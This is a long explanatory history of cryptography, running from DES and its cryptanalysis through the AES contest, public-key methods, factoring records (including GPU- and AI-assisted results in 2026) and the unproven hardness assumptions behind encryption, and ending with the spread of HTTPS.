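In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between the bank's cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorizes a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's team produced a symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share one secret key, and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bureau made the cipher a national standard in 1977 and published the whole procedure.

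DES splits each 64-bit block of plaintext into two halves. In each of its 16 rounds, it scrambles one half together with 48 bits taken from the key, then combines the result with the other half using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. The halves then change roles. The scrambling gets most of its strength from eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without them, the cipher would amount to a set of equations that are easy to solve.

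Outsiders complained that the 56-bit key was too short. The NSA had advised IBM on the design and tried to persuade it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they had compromised on 56. Outsiders also complained that IBM had published the S-boxes but not its reasons for choosing them. Many people suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read everything.

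On the S-boxes the suspicion turned out to be wrong, and almost the reverse of the truth.

### Differential and linear cryptanalysis

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new kind of attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reported that it broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than brute force. Biham and Shamir later extended the attack to all 16 rounds of DES.

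Differential cryptanalysis relies on the same cancellation that let the Americans exploit reused Soviet pads. Here an attacker sends two messages through the cipher that differ in a way he has chosen. Take six bits on their way into an S-box, with made-up key bits 010110:

| | First message | Second message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the key | 001011 | 111111 | 110100 |
| After adding the key | 011101 | 101001 | 110100 |

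The attacker doesn't know the key, so he doesn't know what enters the S-box, but he does know the S-box's table and the difference between the two inputs. There are 32 pairs of inputs with the difference 110100. In the first S-box of DES, these pairs produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and eight of the 32 pairs produce 0010. So an attacker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

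The attacker then follows the likely differences from round to round. The chance that the whole prediction holds is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box on the path, so it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. To compensate, he encrypts a vast number of pairs. When a pair ends with the predicted difference, he can suspect that it followed the predicted path and work back to some bits of the key.

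Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The team called it the T attack and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that for any input difference to an S-box, at most eight of the 32 pairs could give the same output difference. Other rules made differences spread to an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over twelve rounds that makes about 19 S-boxes, each with at most a one-in-four chance of giving the predicted difference, so the full prediction would hold for at most about one pair in 2^38. Further rules lowered the odds again.

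IBM had talked to the NSA and agreed to keep its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own work and admits to strong opinions about DES, but the published attack supports his account. Biham and Shamir needed about 2^47 chosen messages to break the full cipher, and the S-boxes resist their method much better than random tables would.

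In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis. Schneier explains in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* that both attacks are statistical and use large amounts of plaintext and ciphertext to find the key. The linear attack looks for a sum of certain plaintext and ciphertext bits that equals a sum of certain key bits slightly more or less often than half the time. The key bits stay the same from message to message, so the attacker can compute the first sum for many messages, see whether 0 or 1 comes up more often, and learn something about the key. As with a biased coin, a smaller bias takes more trials to detect, and the attack on DES needs about 2^43 messages.

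Both numbers are below 2^56, so by definition DES had lost some bits of security, but the comparison is somewhat misleading, as Coppersmith points out. For a real attacker in the 1990s, brute force was still the easiest way to break DES, because it needs only a little known text and runs on the attacker's own machines. The differential attack needs the owner of the key to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of text chosen by the attacker. Linear cryptanalysis doesn't require chosen text, but it needs 2^43 messages of eight bytes each, all encrypted under the same key. That is 70 terabytes, which would take nearly two years to transmit at ten megabits a second.

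### The machine that tried the keys

Officials continued to say that breaking encrypted messages was impractical. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray computer would need to break one message. Crowell answered that it would take 7,000 years if the message used a 64-bit key. Another official told the Senate in 1998 that breaking a single message with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 personal computers over four months, and that the FBI had no such resources.

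The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. An ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips, which only tried DES keys and discarded the ones that were clearly wrong. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives the budget as $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for parts. Volunteers wrote the software. The core team had fewer than ten people, none full-time.

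In July 1998 the machine took 56 hours to find the key in a contest run by the company RSA Laboratories. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. The machine tried 88.8 billion keys a second. Its designers expected a search to take 4.5 days on average, but this one was a little lucky and covered only a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 the machine and volunteers' computers on the internet together tried 240 billion keys a second and finished another contest in under 23 hours, as EFF (1999) announced.

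These figures make it possible to check what Crowell said. Freeh's $3 million would have bought 14 such machines, which could try every 64-bit key in less than six months. The figures also show how much the key's length mattered when IBM and the NSA bargained over it. A single EFF machine would need 53 minutes to try every key of 48 bits (the length the NSA had wanted), 9 days for 56 bits and more than six years for 64 bits. The machine's speed is roughly proportional to its cost, so halving any of these times would take about twice the money.

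Cryptographers had discussed such machines since the 1970s, and in 1993 Michael Wiener, of the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research, published plans for one that would cost a million dollars. Yet in December 1997 DES was still used in 466 American and 281 foreign products, between a third and a half of the market. According to EFF, Schneier remarked at the time that the real news was how cheaply and easily such a machine could be built. Experts had called DES too weak for twenty years, but people were persuaded to drop it only after a working machine had broken it.

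The fix was easy. Users could encrypt three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES, which made brute force infeasible but tripled the computation. NIST had already begun looking for a faster cipher.

### An open contest

NIST announced the project in January 1997, discussed the criteria at a public workshop in April, and asked for entries in September. The new cipher had to be public and free to use anywhere in the world, to encrypt 128 bits at a time, and to accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Fifteen entries from twelve countries qualified, and NIST then asked the public to attack them.

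NIST judged the candidates first on security, then on cost, which included speed and memory as well as licensing fees, and then on flexibility and simplicity. In August 1999 it selected five finalists. In the last round it received 37 papers for a conference in New York and 136 sets of public comments, which it published. According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), the NIST team liked the idea of numerical scoring but relied on its overall judgment because nobody could agree on the weights.

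In October 2000 NIST selected Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough and said it chose Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. The standard followed in 2001. Some commenters had wanted a second cipher in reserve in case somebody broke the first, but most attendees at the final conference preferred a single one. Companies expected to have to build even a backup cipher into their products.

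Rijndael uses the methods Shannon recommended. It arranges 16 bytes of text in a square. In each round, an S-box replaces every byte, which provides confusion. The cipher then shifts the rows and mixes the columns, which provides diffusion, and adds a fresh portion of key. A change to one byte affects four bytes after the first round and all 16 after the second. By the third round, NIST's statistical tests could no longer distinguish the output from random numbers.

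That did not prove security, since cryptographers at the time could attack six or seven rounds. Looking random is a much weaker property than being hard to break. Enigma, for example, was broken even though its ciphertext had flat letter counts.

### Rounds as a safety margin

Nobody had an attack on any complete finalist. Cryptographers therefore attacked versions with fewer rounds, to see how far they could get. These were the results by 2000:

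| Finalist | Rounds | Rounds attacked | Margin, in NIST's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16, plus 16 simpler mixing rounds | 5 to 11 of the 16 | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 12 to 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 6 or 7 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 7 to 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 6 to 9 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

Many of these attacks were impossible to carry out. The one on seven rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key needed the ciphertext of nearly all 2^128 possible blocks. The one on nine rounds needed the same text encrypted under 255 other keys, each differing from the real key in a way the attacker had chosen. But attacks tend to improve, so a designer wants the full cipher to have more rounds than the best attack can break.

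Extra rounds are a good way to gain that distance because, at least against known shortcuts such as differential and linear attacks, they add far more work for the attacker than for the defender, just as extra key bits do against brute force. A path of differences gets exponentially less likely as it gets longer, while the defender's work grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The differential attack on DES took minutes against eight rounds, but against 16 it needed more text than anyone could obtain.

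The margin is a rough guide at best. Nechvatal and colleagues note that a cipher can be secure with n rounds even if it can be broken with n − 1, and that the measure penalizes ciphers that have been studied more. Rounds in different ciphers also do different amounts of work. The margin is of little use in predicting resistance to a wholly new kind of attack, which is what worried Rijndael's critics. Its S-box has an unusually simple formula, with only nine terms. One commenter calculated that if five rounds could be written as an expression with just a million terms, an attacker could break the cipher by solving a large system of equations. He did not show that such an expression existed. NIST concluded that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

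NIST also declined to add rounds to Rijndael, although several commenters asked for them. Serpent's designers argued that their cipher was the safest finalist because it had many more rounds than it needed, but the extra rounds made it slow. NIST effectively decided that a margin of a bit more than three rounds out of ten was enough for Rijndael with a 128-bit key, and that a larger margin did not justify slowing the cipher further.

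So far that decision has held up well. The best-known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is from *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, which Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published in 2011. It takes about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128. At 10^18 steps a second, it would still take about three trillion years. The attack that AI systems found in 2026 applies to seven rounds.

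### Was it the mathematics or the public review?

Kerckhoffs had asked for ciphers that remain secure when the enemy knows the design. The AES contest went further by letting anyone, including potential enemies, help choose the design. Many cryptographers conclude that public review, more than any theorem, gave defenders their advantage.

Shannon's theorem, the only one that guarantees secrecy, requires impractically long keys. For short keys there was only a conjecture, and the man who made it could not apply it successfully to his own machine. Designers after DES at first did little better. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, observe that designers had based many newer ciphers on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments", and their method worked against a series of them. Once they published it, every serious designer had to show that a new cipher resisted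 it.

Public review also produced designers who knew how to attack ciphers. In Friedman and Rowlett's day only a government could provide that training, but by the 1990s universities offered it. Biham helped design Serpent, and Twofish's own team found the best attacks on it. A former NSA employee told Schneier that many of the agency's cryptographers kept Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* by their desks in those years, although they were not allowed to cite it.

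But a few organizations could evidently build strong ciphers without public review. The S-boxes in DES came out of secret review, and they resisted an attack that no outsider published until about 16 years later. SIGABA was also developed in secret.

But they could not give anyone else a good reason to trust the result. The NSA strengthened DES where it expected foreign attackers to find shortcuts, but it also pushed for a shorter key, which helped anyone who could afford to search all the possible keys. Outsiders had no way to tell the helpful advice from the harmful. They guessed right about the key because anyone can count the possible keys, but wrong about the S-boxes because judging those took knowledge that was still secret. Public review was valuable mainly because it let people with different interests check the same design.

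DES did not begin to disappear until two decades after critics publicly objected to its 56-bit keys, partly because the US government kept encouraging its use and restricted the export of stronger encryption.

Reviewers can find a cipher's weaknesses, but its mathematics determines how much harder it is to break than to use. If the work of breaking ciphers rose only in proportion to the work of using them, even the most thorough contest would have produced a cipher that a rich state could break. Because the work of breaking them instead grows exponentially with key length, as Nash described, a phone can easily use a 128-bit key that an intelligence agency has no realistic hope of finding. Review provides the evidence that a particular cipher has this property. The standard needed both mathematics and review, and it also needed cheap computers, because Rijndael takes ten rounds of calculation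 for every 16 letters, too many for a clerk to do by hand.

The evidence that AES is secure has grown stronger since 2001, because attacks on it have now failed for a quarter of a century, up from three years when the contest ended. But this evidence covers only published attacks. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis about 16 years before the public did, and an agency with a similar lead today would have the same reasons to keep it secret.

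## 1976 onward: public-key cryptography and its unproven foundations

AES still needs a key that both sides already share. A courier can deliver one within an army, but is no help to a customer and an online shop that have never been in contact. The number of keys also grows faster than the number of people. A thousand people who all want to write to each other privately need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Until the 1970s, nearly everyone in the field assumed that two people must share a secret before they can exchange one.

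### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, thought of a way around this. His instructor rejected it as a course project, and no journal published it until 1978.

Cryptographers usually call the two people Alice and Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. Alice writes a million short messages, each containing a different serial number and a different long random key. She encrypts each message with a weak cipher that has only a million possible keys. Each encrypted message is a puzzle, and she sends Bob all of them in random order. Bob picks one, tries the weak keys until one opens it, and sends back unencrypted the serial number inside. Alice looks up the long key that went with that number, and now they both have it.

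Eve has heard everything, but she doesn't know which puzzle Bob picked, so she may have to open all million, at up to a million trials each. Alice and Bob do about a million steps each, while Eve does up to a trillion. At a million trials a second, Bob needs at most one second and Eve up to twelve days.

In general, if the honest users do n steps, Eve needs about n^2. This advantage is too small for practical security. An attacker who can try 10^18 keys a second, the rate assumed earlier for AES, would finish Eve's trillion trials in a microsecond. To match the security of a 128-bit key, Alice would have to make 2^64 puzzles, and Bob, at a billion trials a second, could need 585 years to solve the one he picks.

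In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich studied methods that treat the scrambling function as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs and nothing about how it works inside. They proved that if the honest users call the function n times, an eavesdropper needs at most about n^6 calls. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody lowered this to about n^2 in 2009, so Merkle's puzzles are essentially the best method of this kind. The proofs count only calls to the function and put no limit on the eavesdropper's other computation. A larger advantage therefore has to come from some further problem that is hard to solve, as it does in public-key cryptography.

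### Diffie-Hellman and RSA

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published such a method in 1976. Alice and Bob agree in public on a prime number, say 29, and a base, say 2. After every multiplication they divide by 29 and keep only the remainder.

Alice secretly chooses the number 5. She computes 2^5 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29, and sends Bob the 3. Bob secretly chooses 12, computes 2^12 = 4,096, which leaves 7, and sends Alice the 7. Alice raises Bob's 7 to her secret power, and 7^5 = 16,807 leaves 16. Bob raises Alice's 3 to his, and 3^12 = 531,441 also leaves 16. Both have calculated the remainder of 2^60, so 16 is their shared key.

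Eve has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7. To get the key, she needs to know which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29, a problem called the discrete logarithm. The remainders of successive powers jump around (2, 4, 8, 16, 3, 6, 12, 24, 19, …), so she can't tell from a near miss whether to try a higher or lower power. With a prime as small as 29, she can try all the powers. With a prime of 2,048 bits, she would have far too many to try, but Alice would need at most about four thousand multiplications, because she can square repeatedly instead of multiplying by 2 each time.

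A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method now called RSA, after their initials. Bob picks two primes, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with an exponent, 3. To send him the letter G, the seventh in the alphabet, Alice computes 7^3 = 343. Dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 13, which is the ciphertext.

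Bob decrypts by raising 13 to the power of 27 and again keeping the remainder after division by 55, which gives 7. He found 27 by subtracting one from each prime, multiplying the results (4 × 10 = 40), and looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 3 and divides by 40. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can do the same. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits each. Real systems also add random padding to the message, because otherwise Eve could encrypt every letter herself and compare the results with the encrypted message.

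The same keys also produce digital signatures, values that only the owner of the secret key can make but anyone can check. Bob signs the number 7 by raising it to his secret power and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 28. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 28 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7.

Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found all this earlier. James Ellis argued in 1970 that people could encrypt without sharing a secret first. Clifford Cocks worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson worked out the equivalent of Diffie-Hellman in 1974. GCHQ made little use of the discoveries and kept them secret until 1997.

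Today a browser and a website typically use a version of Diffie-Hellman to agree on a key, check a signature to make sure no impostor sits between them, and then switch to AES, which is much faster. An attacker who can solve the public-key problem gets the AES key without attacking AES.

### A smaller advantage for the defender

There are much faster ways to attack RSA than brute force, which would mean trying every prime that might divide the public number. The faster methods use the fact that two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by that number usually reveal one of its factors.

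For example, 1,357 can be factored using the squares of 37 and 40. Dividing 37^2 by 1,357 leaves 12, and dividing 40^2 by it leaves 243. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, since 12 × 243 = 2,916 = 54^2. Dividing 37 × 40 = 1,480 by 1,357 leaves 123. So 123^2 and 54^2 leave the same remainder, which means 1,357 divides 123^2 − 54^2. That difference equals (123 − 54) × (123 + 54), or 69 × 177. The largest number that divides both 69 and 1,357 is 23, and 1,357 = 23 × 59.

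For large numbers most of the work goes into collecting remainders that split into small primes, as 12 and 243 do, a step called sieving. The attacker then solves an enormous system of equations to find a combination whose product is a square. The best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. It produces smaller remainders, which are more likely to split. Factoring a number N takes it roughly

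exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. The length of the key is proportional to ln N, so the exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the key's length. With brute force against AES, the exponent grows in proportion to the length itself. RSA keys therefore have to be much longer for the same security, and the gap widens as the security level rises. NIST's guidelines give these equivalences:

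| Bits of security | AES-type key | Elliptic-curve key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 bits | 160 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 112 | 112 bits | 224 bits | 2,048 bits |
| 128 | 128 bits | 256 bits | 3,072 bits |
| 192 | 192 bits | 384 bits | 7,680 bits |
| 256 | 256 bits | 512 bits | 15,360 bits |

These figures are less exact than they look. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook calculates that a 2,048-bit key provides 107 bits of security, and a difference of five bits changes the attacker's work by a factor of 32.

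Elliptic-curve cryptography, which Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed separately in 1985, is Diffie-Hellman with points on a curve in place of ordinary numbers. Nobody has found an equivalent of sieving for well-chosen curves, and the best known attack on a k-bit key takes about 2^(k/2) steps. Designers of most new systems prefer it for that reason. However, a large quantum computer could break both it and RSA with the algorithm Peter Shor developed in the 1990s. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) is about that algorithm.

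Going from 128 to 256 bits of security adds much more work for a defender using RSA than for one using elliptic curves. An RSA key becomes five times as long. With ordinary long multiplication, each multiplication then takes 25 times the work, and decrypting or signing requires five times as many multiplications, so the total work is about 125 times as much. A server that now signs something in a millisecond would need an eighth of a second. Faster ways to multiply would bring the factor down to perhaps 60. For elliptic curves, the same estimate with long multiplication gives a factor of about eight.

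| Method | Defender's extra work to go from 128 to 256 bits |
|---|---|
| AES | 1.4 times |
| Elliptic curves | about 8 times |
| RSA | about 125 times |
| Merkle's puzzles | 1.8 × 10^19 times |

In each case the attacker's work rises by a factor of 2^128, so even with RSA, longer keys strongly favor the defender. But RSA has a smaller safety margin, because a modest improvement in factoring forces defenders to lengthen their keys considerably.

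### The factoring record

In August 1977, Scientific American printed a message that the inventors of RSA had encrypted with a 129-digit number. They offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Rivest estimated that factoring a number about that size would take 40 quadrillion years.

Seventeen years later, in April 1994, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors. They had used spare time on some 1,600 volunteers' computers, recruited over the internet. The decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

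Most of the error was in the forecast itself, although people often cite this as a case of unforeseen progress. The team did use a sieve that Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. But Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's 1978 paper gave a formula for the best method they knew of, and it implies that a computer doing a million steps a second would need about 20,000 years. The magazine's estimate was more than a trillion times higher. The 1978 paper recommended using 200-digit numbers, and another team factored one of that length in 2005.

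The company RSA Security published a list of further challenge numbers in 1991. Some of their names give the length in decimal digits and others in bits.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | 1994 | about 1,600 volunteers' computers |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1999 | about 36 computer-years |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | about 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | 2019 | about 900 core-years |
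| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | up to 2,048 GPUs at once |

A core-year is a year of work by one processor core. GPUs are graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once and also run most AI systems. Old factoring records quickly become easy to match. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a factoring program for GPUs, now reportedly factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds on a single chip.

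*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored RSA-250 using tens of thousands of machines over several months. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026, about two weeks after starting the main computation. He used the number field sieve and the same free software as the RSA-250 team, but moved the heavy work to GPUs. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarizes his technical account. Sieving took more than three quarters of the time and produced 8.3 billion distinct usable results, which were used to build a system of equations with 656 million rows. Cognition's AI programming agents helped write and tune the code and organize the computation. Lu put the cost at about $414,000 and said that sieving was now roughly ten times cheaper than with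 the best previously public methods.

Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, or some 8,100 core-years. Lu needed about 13 GPU-years, so by that estimate each GPU did the work of around 600 of the older cores.

RSA-896 followed sixteen days later. Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, states in *RSA-896* (2026) that he factored it with Anthropic's AI system Claude on September 19. He gives both 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the factorization by multiplying them, but he describes neither the method nor the cost. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the computation used otherwise idle GPUs, and Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few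 People* (2026) reports how many. By the formula above, RSA-896 takes two to three times as much work to factor as RSA-260. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous site that tracks these records, attributes both results to faster engineering of the known sieve.

The public factoring record rose by 67 bits in six years without any known advance in the underlying mathematics. AI seems to have contributed mainly through programming. That still matters for the balance between attack and defense, because one engineer with a large budget for chips can now do what used to take a team of specialists.

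Today's keys are still far too expensive to break this way. Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 17 billion (2^34) times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost around seven quadrillion dollars, some sixty times the world's annual economic output.

Each RSA user also has a separate key, so factoring one number normally exposes only one user's messages, whereas breaking an Enigma key exposed a whole network's. Attackers can regain part of the advantage they had against Enigma by factoring many keys of the same length together, which lets them share some of the work. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an improvement to this approach that AI agents from Google DeepMind found with researchers in San Diego and France. It cuts the average work for each further 1,024-bit key to about one-thirtieth of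 what earlier methods of this kind required.

### What nobody has proved

In late November 2026, a rumor spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were reviewing the matter. The paper Anthropic then released was about lattice-based cryptography and did not affect RSA (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026).

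Experts could say that the rumor was unlikely, but they could not cite a theorem against it, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A method may exist that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. Even such a method might be too slow to be practical. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* considers one that takes n^10 steps for an n-bit number. For RSA-2048, that comes to 1.3 × 10^33 steps, or 41 million years at 10^18 steps a second.

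Mathematicians have also proved upper limits on how long factoring takes. The running time of the number field sieve is partly conjecture, and the best proven limit, by Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance in 1992, grows considerably faster. In November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic of a limit with the same cube-root growth as the sieve, though Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) cautions that others still had to examine its validity. The new limit has a constant of 105 where the sieve's formula has 1.923. For a 2,048-bit number, leaving out smaller terms, the new limit is about 2^6,400 steps, while the 1992 limit is about 2^146. The new limit is lower than the 1992 one only for numbers far longer than any RSA key in use.

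Cryptographers need one-way functions, which a computer can calculate quickly but can't quickly reverse. More exactly, if somebody picks an input at random and publishes only the output, no polynomial-time method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, and so is using AES to encrypt a fixed text, with the key as input and the encrypted text as output.

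Proving that any one-way function exists would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, Eve could quickly answer any question of the form "does some input beginning with 0 give this output?", because a proposed input can be checked quickly. She could find the first digit this way, then the second, and so on, recovering the whole input with one question per digit.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that public-key cryptography is secure. It would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, but a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Factoring is also probably not among the hardest problems in NP, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

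RSA might also fail even if factoring stays hard, since nobody has shown that reading RSA messages without the key requires factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack on unpadded RSA that would lower the security of a 2,048-bit key from 112 bits to 90. The attack first requires a device holding the secret key to process billions of numbers that the attacker chooses, which a well-run service would notice and block.

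Every public-key scheme in use thus rests on a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that some mathematical problem has no quick solution. AES rests on one too. The one-time pad needs no such assumption, but Shannon showed that its key must be at least as long as the message.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, any of which might be ours. He imagined a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass his star pupil, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, by posing a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution the teacher can show to the class. Cryptography needs the same kind of problem, with the attacker in Gauss's place.

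| World | What is true in it | What defenders have |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, so Gauss can solve anything whose solution the teacher can check | One-time pads and couriers |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | Little more than in Algorithmica |
| Pessiland | The teacher can easily find hard problems, but not together with their solutions | Little more than in Algorithmica |
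| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Ciphers with shared keys, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Strangers can also agree on keys |

People who use RSA or Diffie-Hellman are betting that they live in Cryptomania.

In Minicrypt, ciphers like AES could still work for anyone who has already shared a key. Signatures would also survive, because they need only a one-way function f. Suppose Alice will have to answer yes or no tomorrow. Today she picks two random secrets, applies f to each and publishes the results, one labeled "yes" and the other "no". Tomorrow she reveals the secret for her answer. Anyone can apply f to it and check that the result matches the one she published. To change her answer, a forger would have to reverse f. Leslie Lamport published this scheme in 1979, and later work extended it to long messages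 and repeated use. A phone could therefore still check that a software update came from its manufacturer.

Strangers would have a harder time communicating securely. They could use Merkle's puzzles, though the n^2 work these require of an eavesdropper is inadequate, or go through a trusted center that shares one key with each user. A thousand people would then need only a thousand keys, but the center could read everything they write. Mobile networks already work somewhat like this, since every SIM card holds a key that the phone company also knows.

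Algorithmica would be much worse. An attacker who knew a little of a message's original text could work out its AES key, and could forge any signature that relied on a one-way function. How soon this mattered would depend on how fast the methods ran, as with the n^10 example. One-time pads would still be secure, and they are easier to use than in the 1940s. A single terabyte drive holds enough random key for about twenty years of continuous speech at 12 kilobits a second. But somebody has to carry the drive to the other person and guard both copies, so mostly governments, banks and people who can meet would be able to send private messages.

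### How much the failed attacks show

Since no one has proved public-key cryptography secure, confidence in it rests on the failure of attempts to break it. That failure can be read as strong evidence. Factoring interested mathematicians long before it had any use, and since 1977 anyone who found a fast method could have become famous by publishing it or rich by misusing it. On ordinary computers, the running time of the best general method still grows with the size of the number at the same rate as it did in about 1990. Factoring records since then have come from better software and hardware, as one would expect if the easy mathematical ideas had run out.

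Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, disagrees on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He writes that too few people have worked on these problems, even on RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He is more confident about ciphers like AES, whose designers can make them as messy as they like. Public-key schemes need a problem with enough mathematical structure to let the owner of the secret key reverse the encryption, and attackers can exploit that structure too. People have found only a handful of such problems.

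The history of discrete logarithms supports Green. In 1984 Coppersmith, who had been on the DES team, published a method for computing them in one family of number systems, those of small characteristic. It stayed close to the best available for almost thirty years. Then in 2013 Antoine Joux and others found much faster methods, and cryptographers had to give up the schemes that relied on those systems. The number field sieve has now gone without a much faster replacement for only slightly longer than Coppersmith's method did.

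The estimated difficulty of the ordinary Diffie-Hellman problem has also changed, though much less. In *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021) solved a factoring problem and a discrete logarithm problem of the same size on the same machines. Experts had commonly believed that discrete logarithms were at least ten times harder than factoring at equal size. The discrete logarithm proved about three times harder, according to *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, and both computations took much less work than earlier records had suggested.

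The failed attacks are good evidence that the tools number theorists already use offer no fast way to factor large numbers. They are weaker evidence about untried tools, because repeated attempts with similar methods add little after the first few. Like the record on AES, the record of these attacks also covers only published work, and GCHQ discovered RSA in secret four years before public researchers did.

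AI systems that can do cryptanalysis could make many of the missing attempts. Green thinks the timing is good, because the world is already replacing RSA and elliptic curves and can still change its choice of successors. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the known hard problems at once, or if we turn out to live in Minicrypt. In either case, there would be no public-key scheme to switch to.

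## 1990s to today: how attackers get at encrypted data without breaking the cipher

A cipher protects only the messages that people encrypt with it. In 2015, fourteen years after AES became a standard, more than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser still crossed the internet as plaintext. Anyone who controlled a cable or a café's wireless network along the way could read them. Security in practice therefore depends partly on how widely people use encryption, and defenders have done very well at getting people to use it.

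### Encryption by default

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of pages opened in Chrome that arrive over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. The share was between 30 and 45 percent in 2015, reached 95 to 99 percent around 2020, and has hardly moved since. Much of the remainder is pages on private networks, such as a home router's settings page. On public sites alone, the share is about 97 percent on Linux and over 99 percent on Macs and Android phones. Thompson and colleagues still worry about the rest, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page to send a browser to a dangerous site.

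One reason for the rise is that encryption became free. To encrypt its connections, a website needs a certificate, which is a statement signed by an organization that browsers trust, saying that a particular public key belongs to the site. Site owners used to buy certificates and install them by hand. In September 2015 the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group began issuing them automatically and at no charge through a service called Let's Encrypt, which now often issues ten million a day. Firefox figures cited in Internet Security Research Group (2025) show the encrypted share of connections rising from under 30 percent to about 80 percent worldwide, and to nearly 95 percent in the United States. Chrome's figures are higher.

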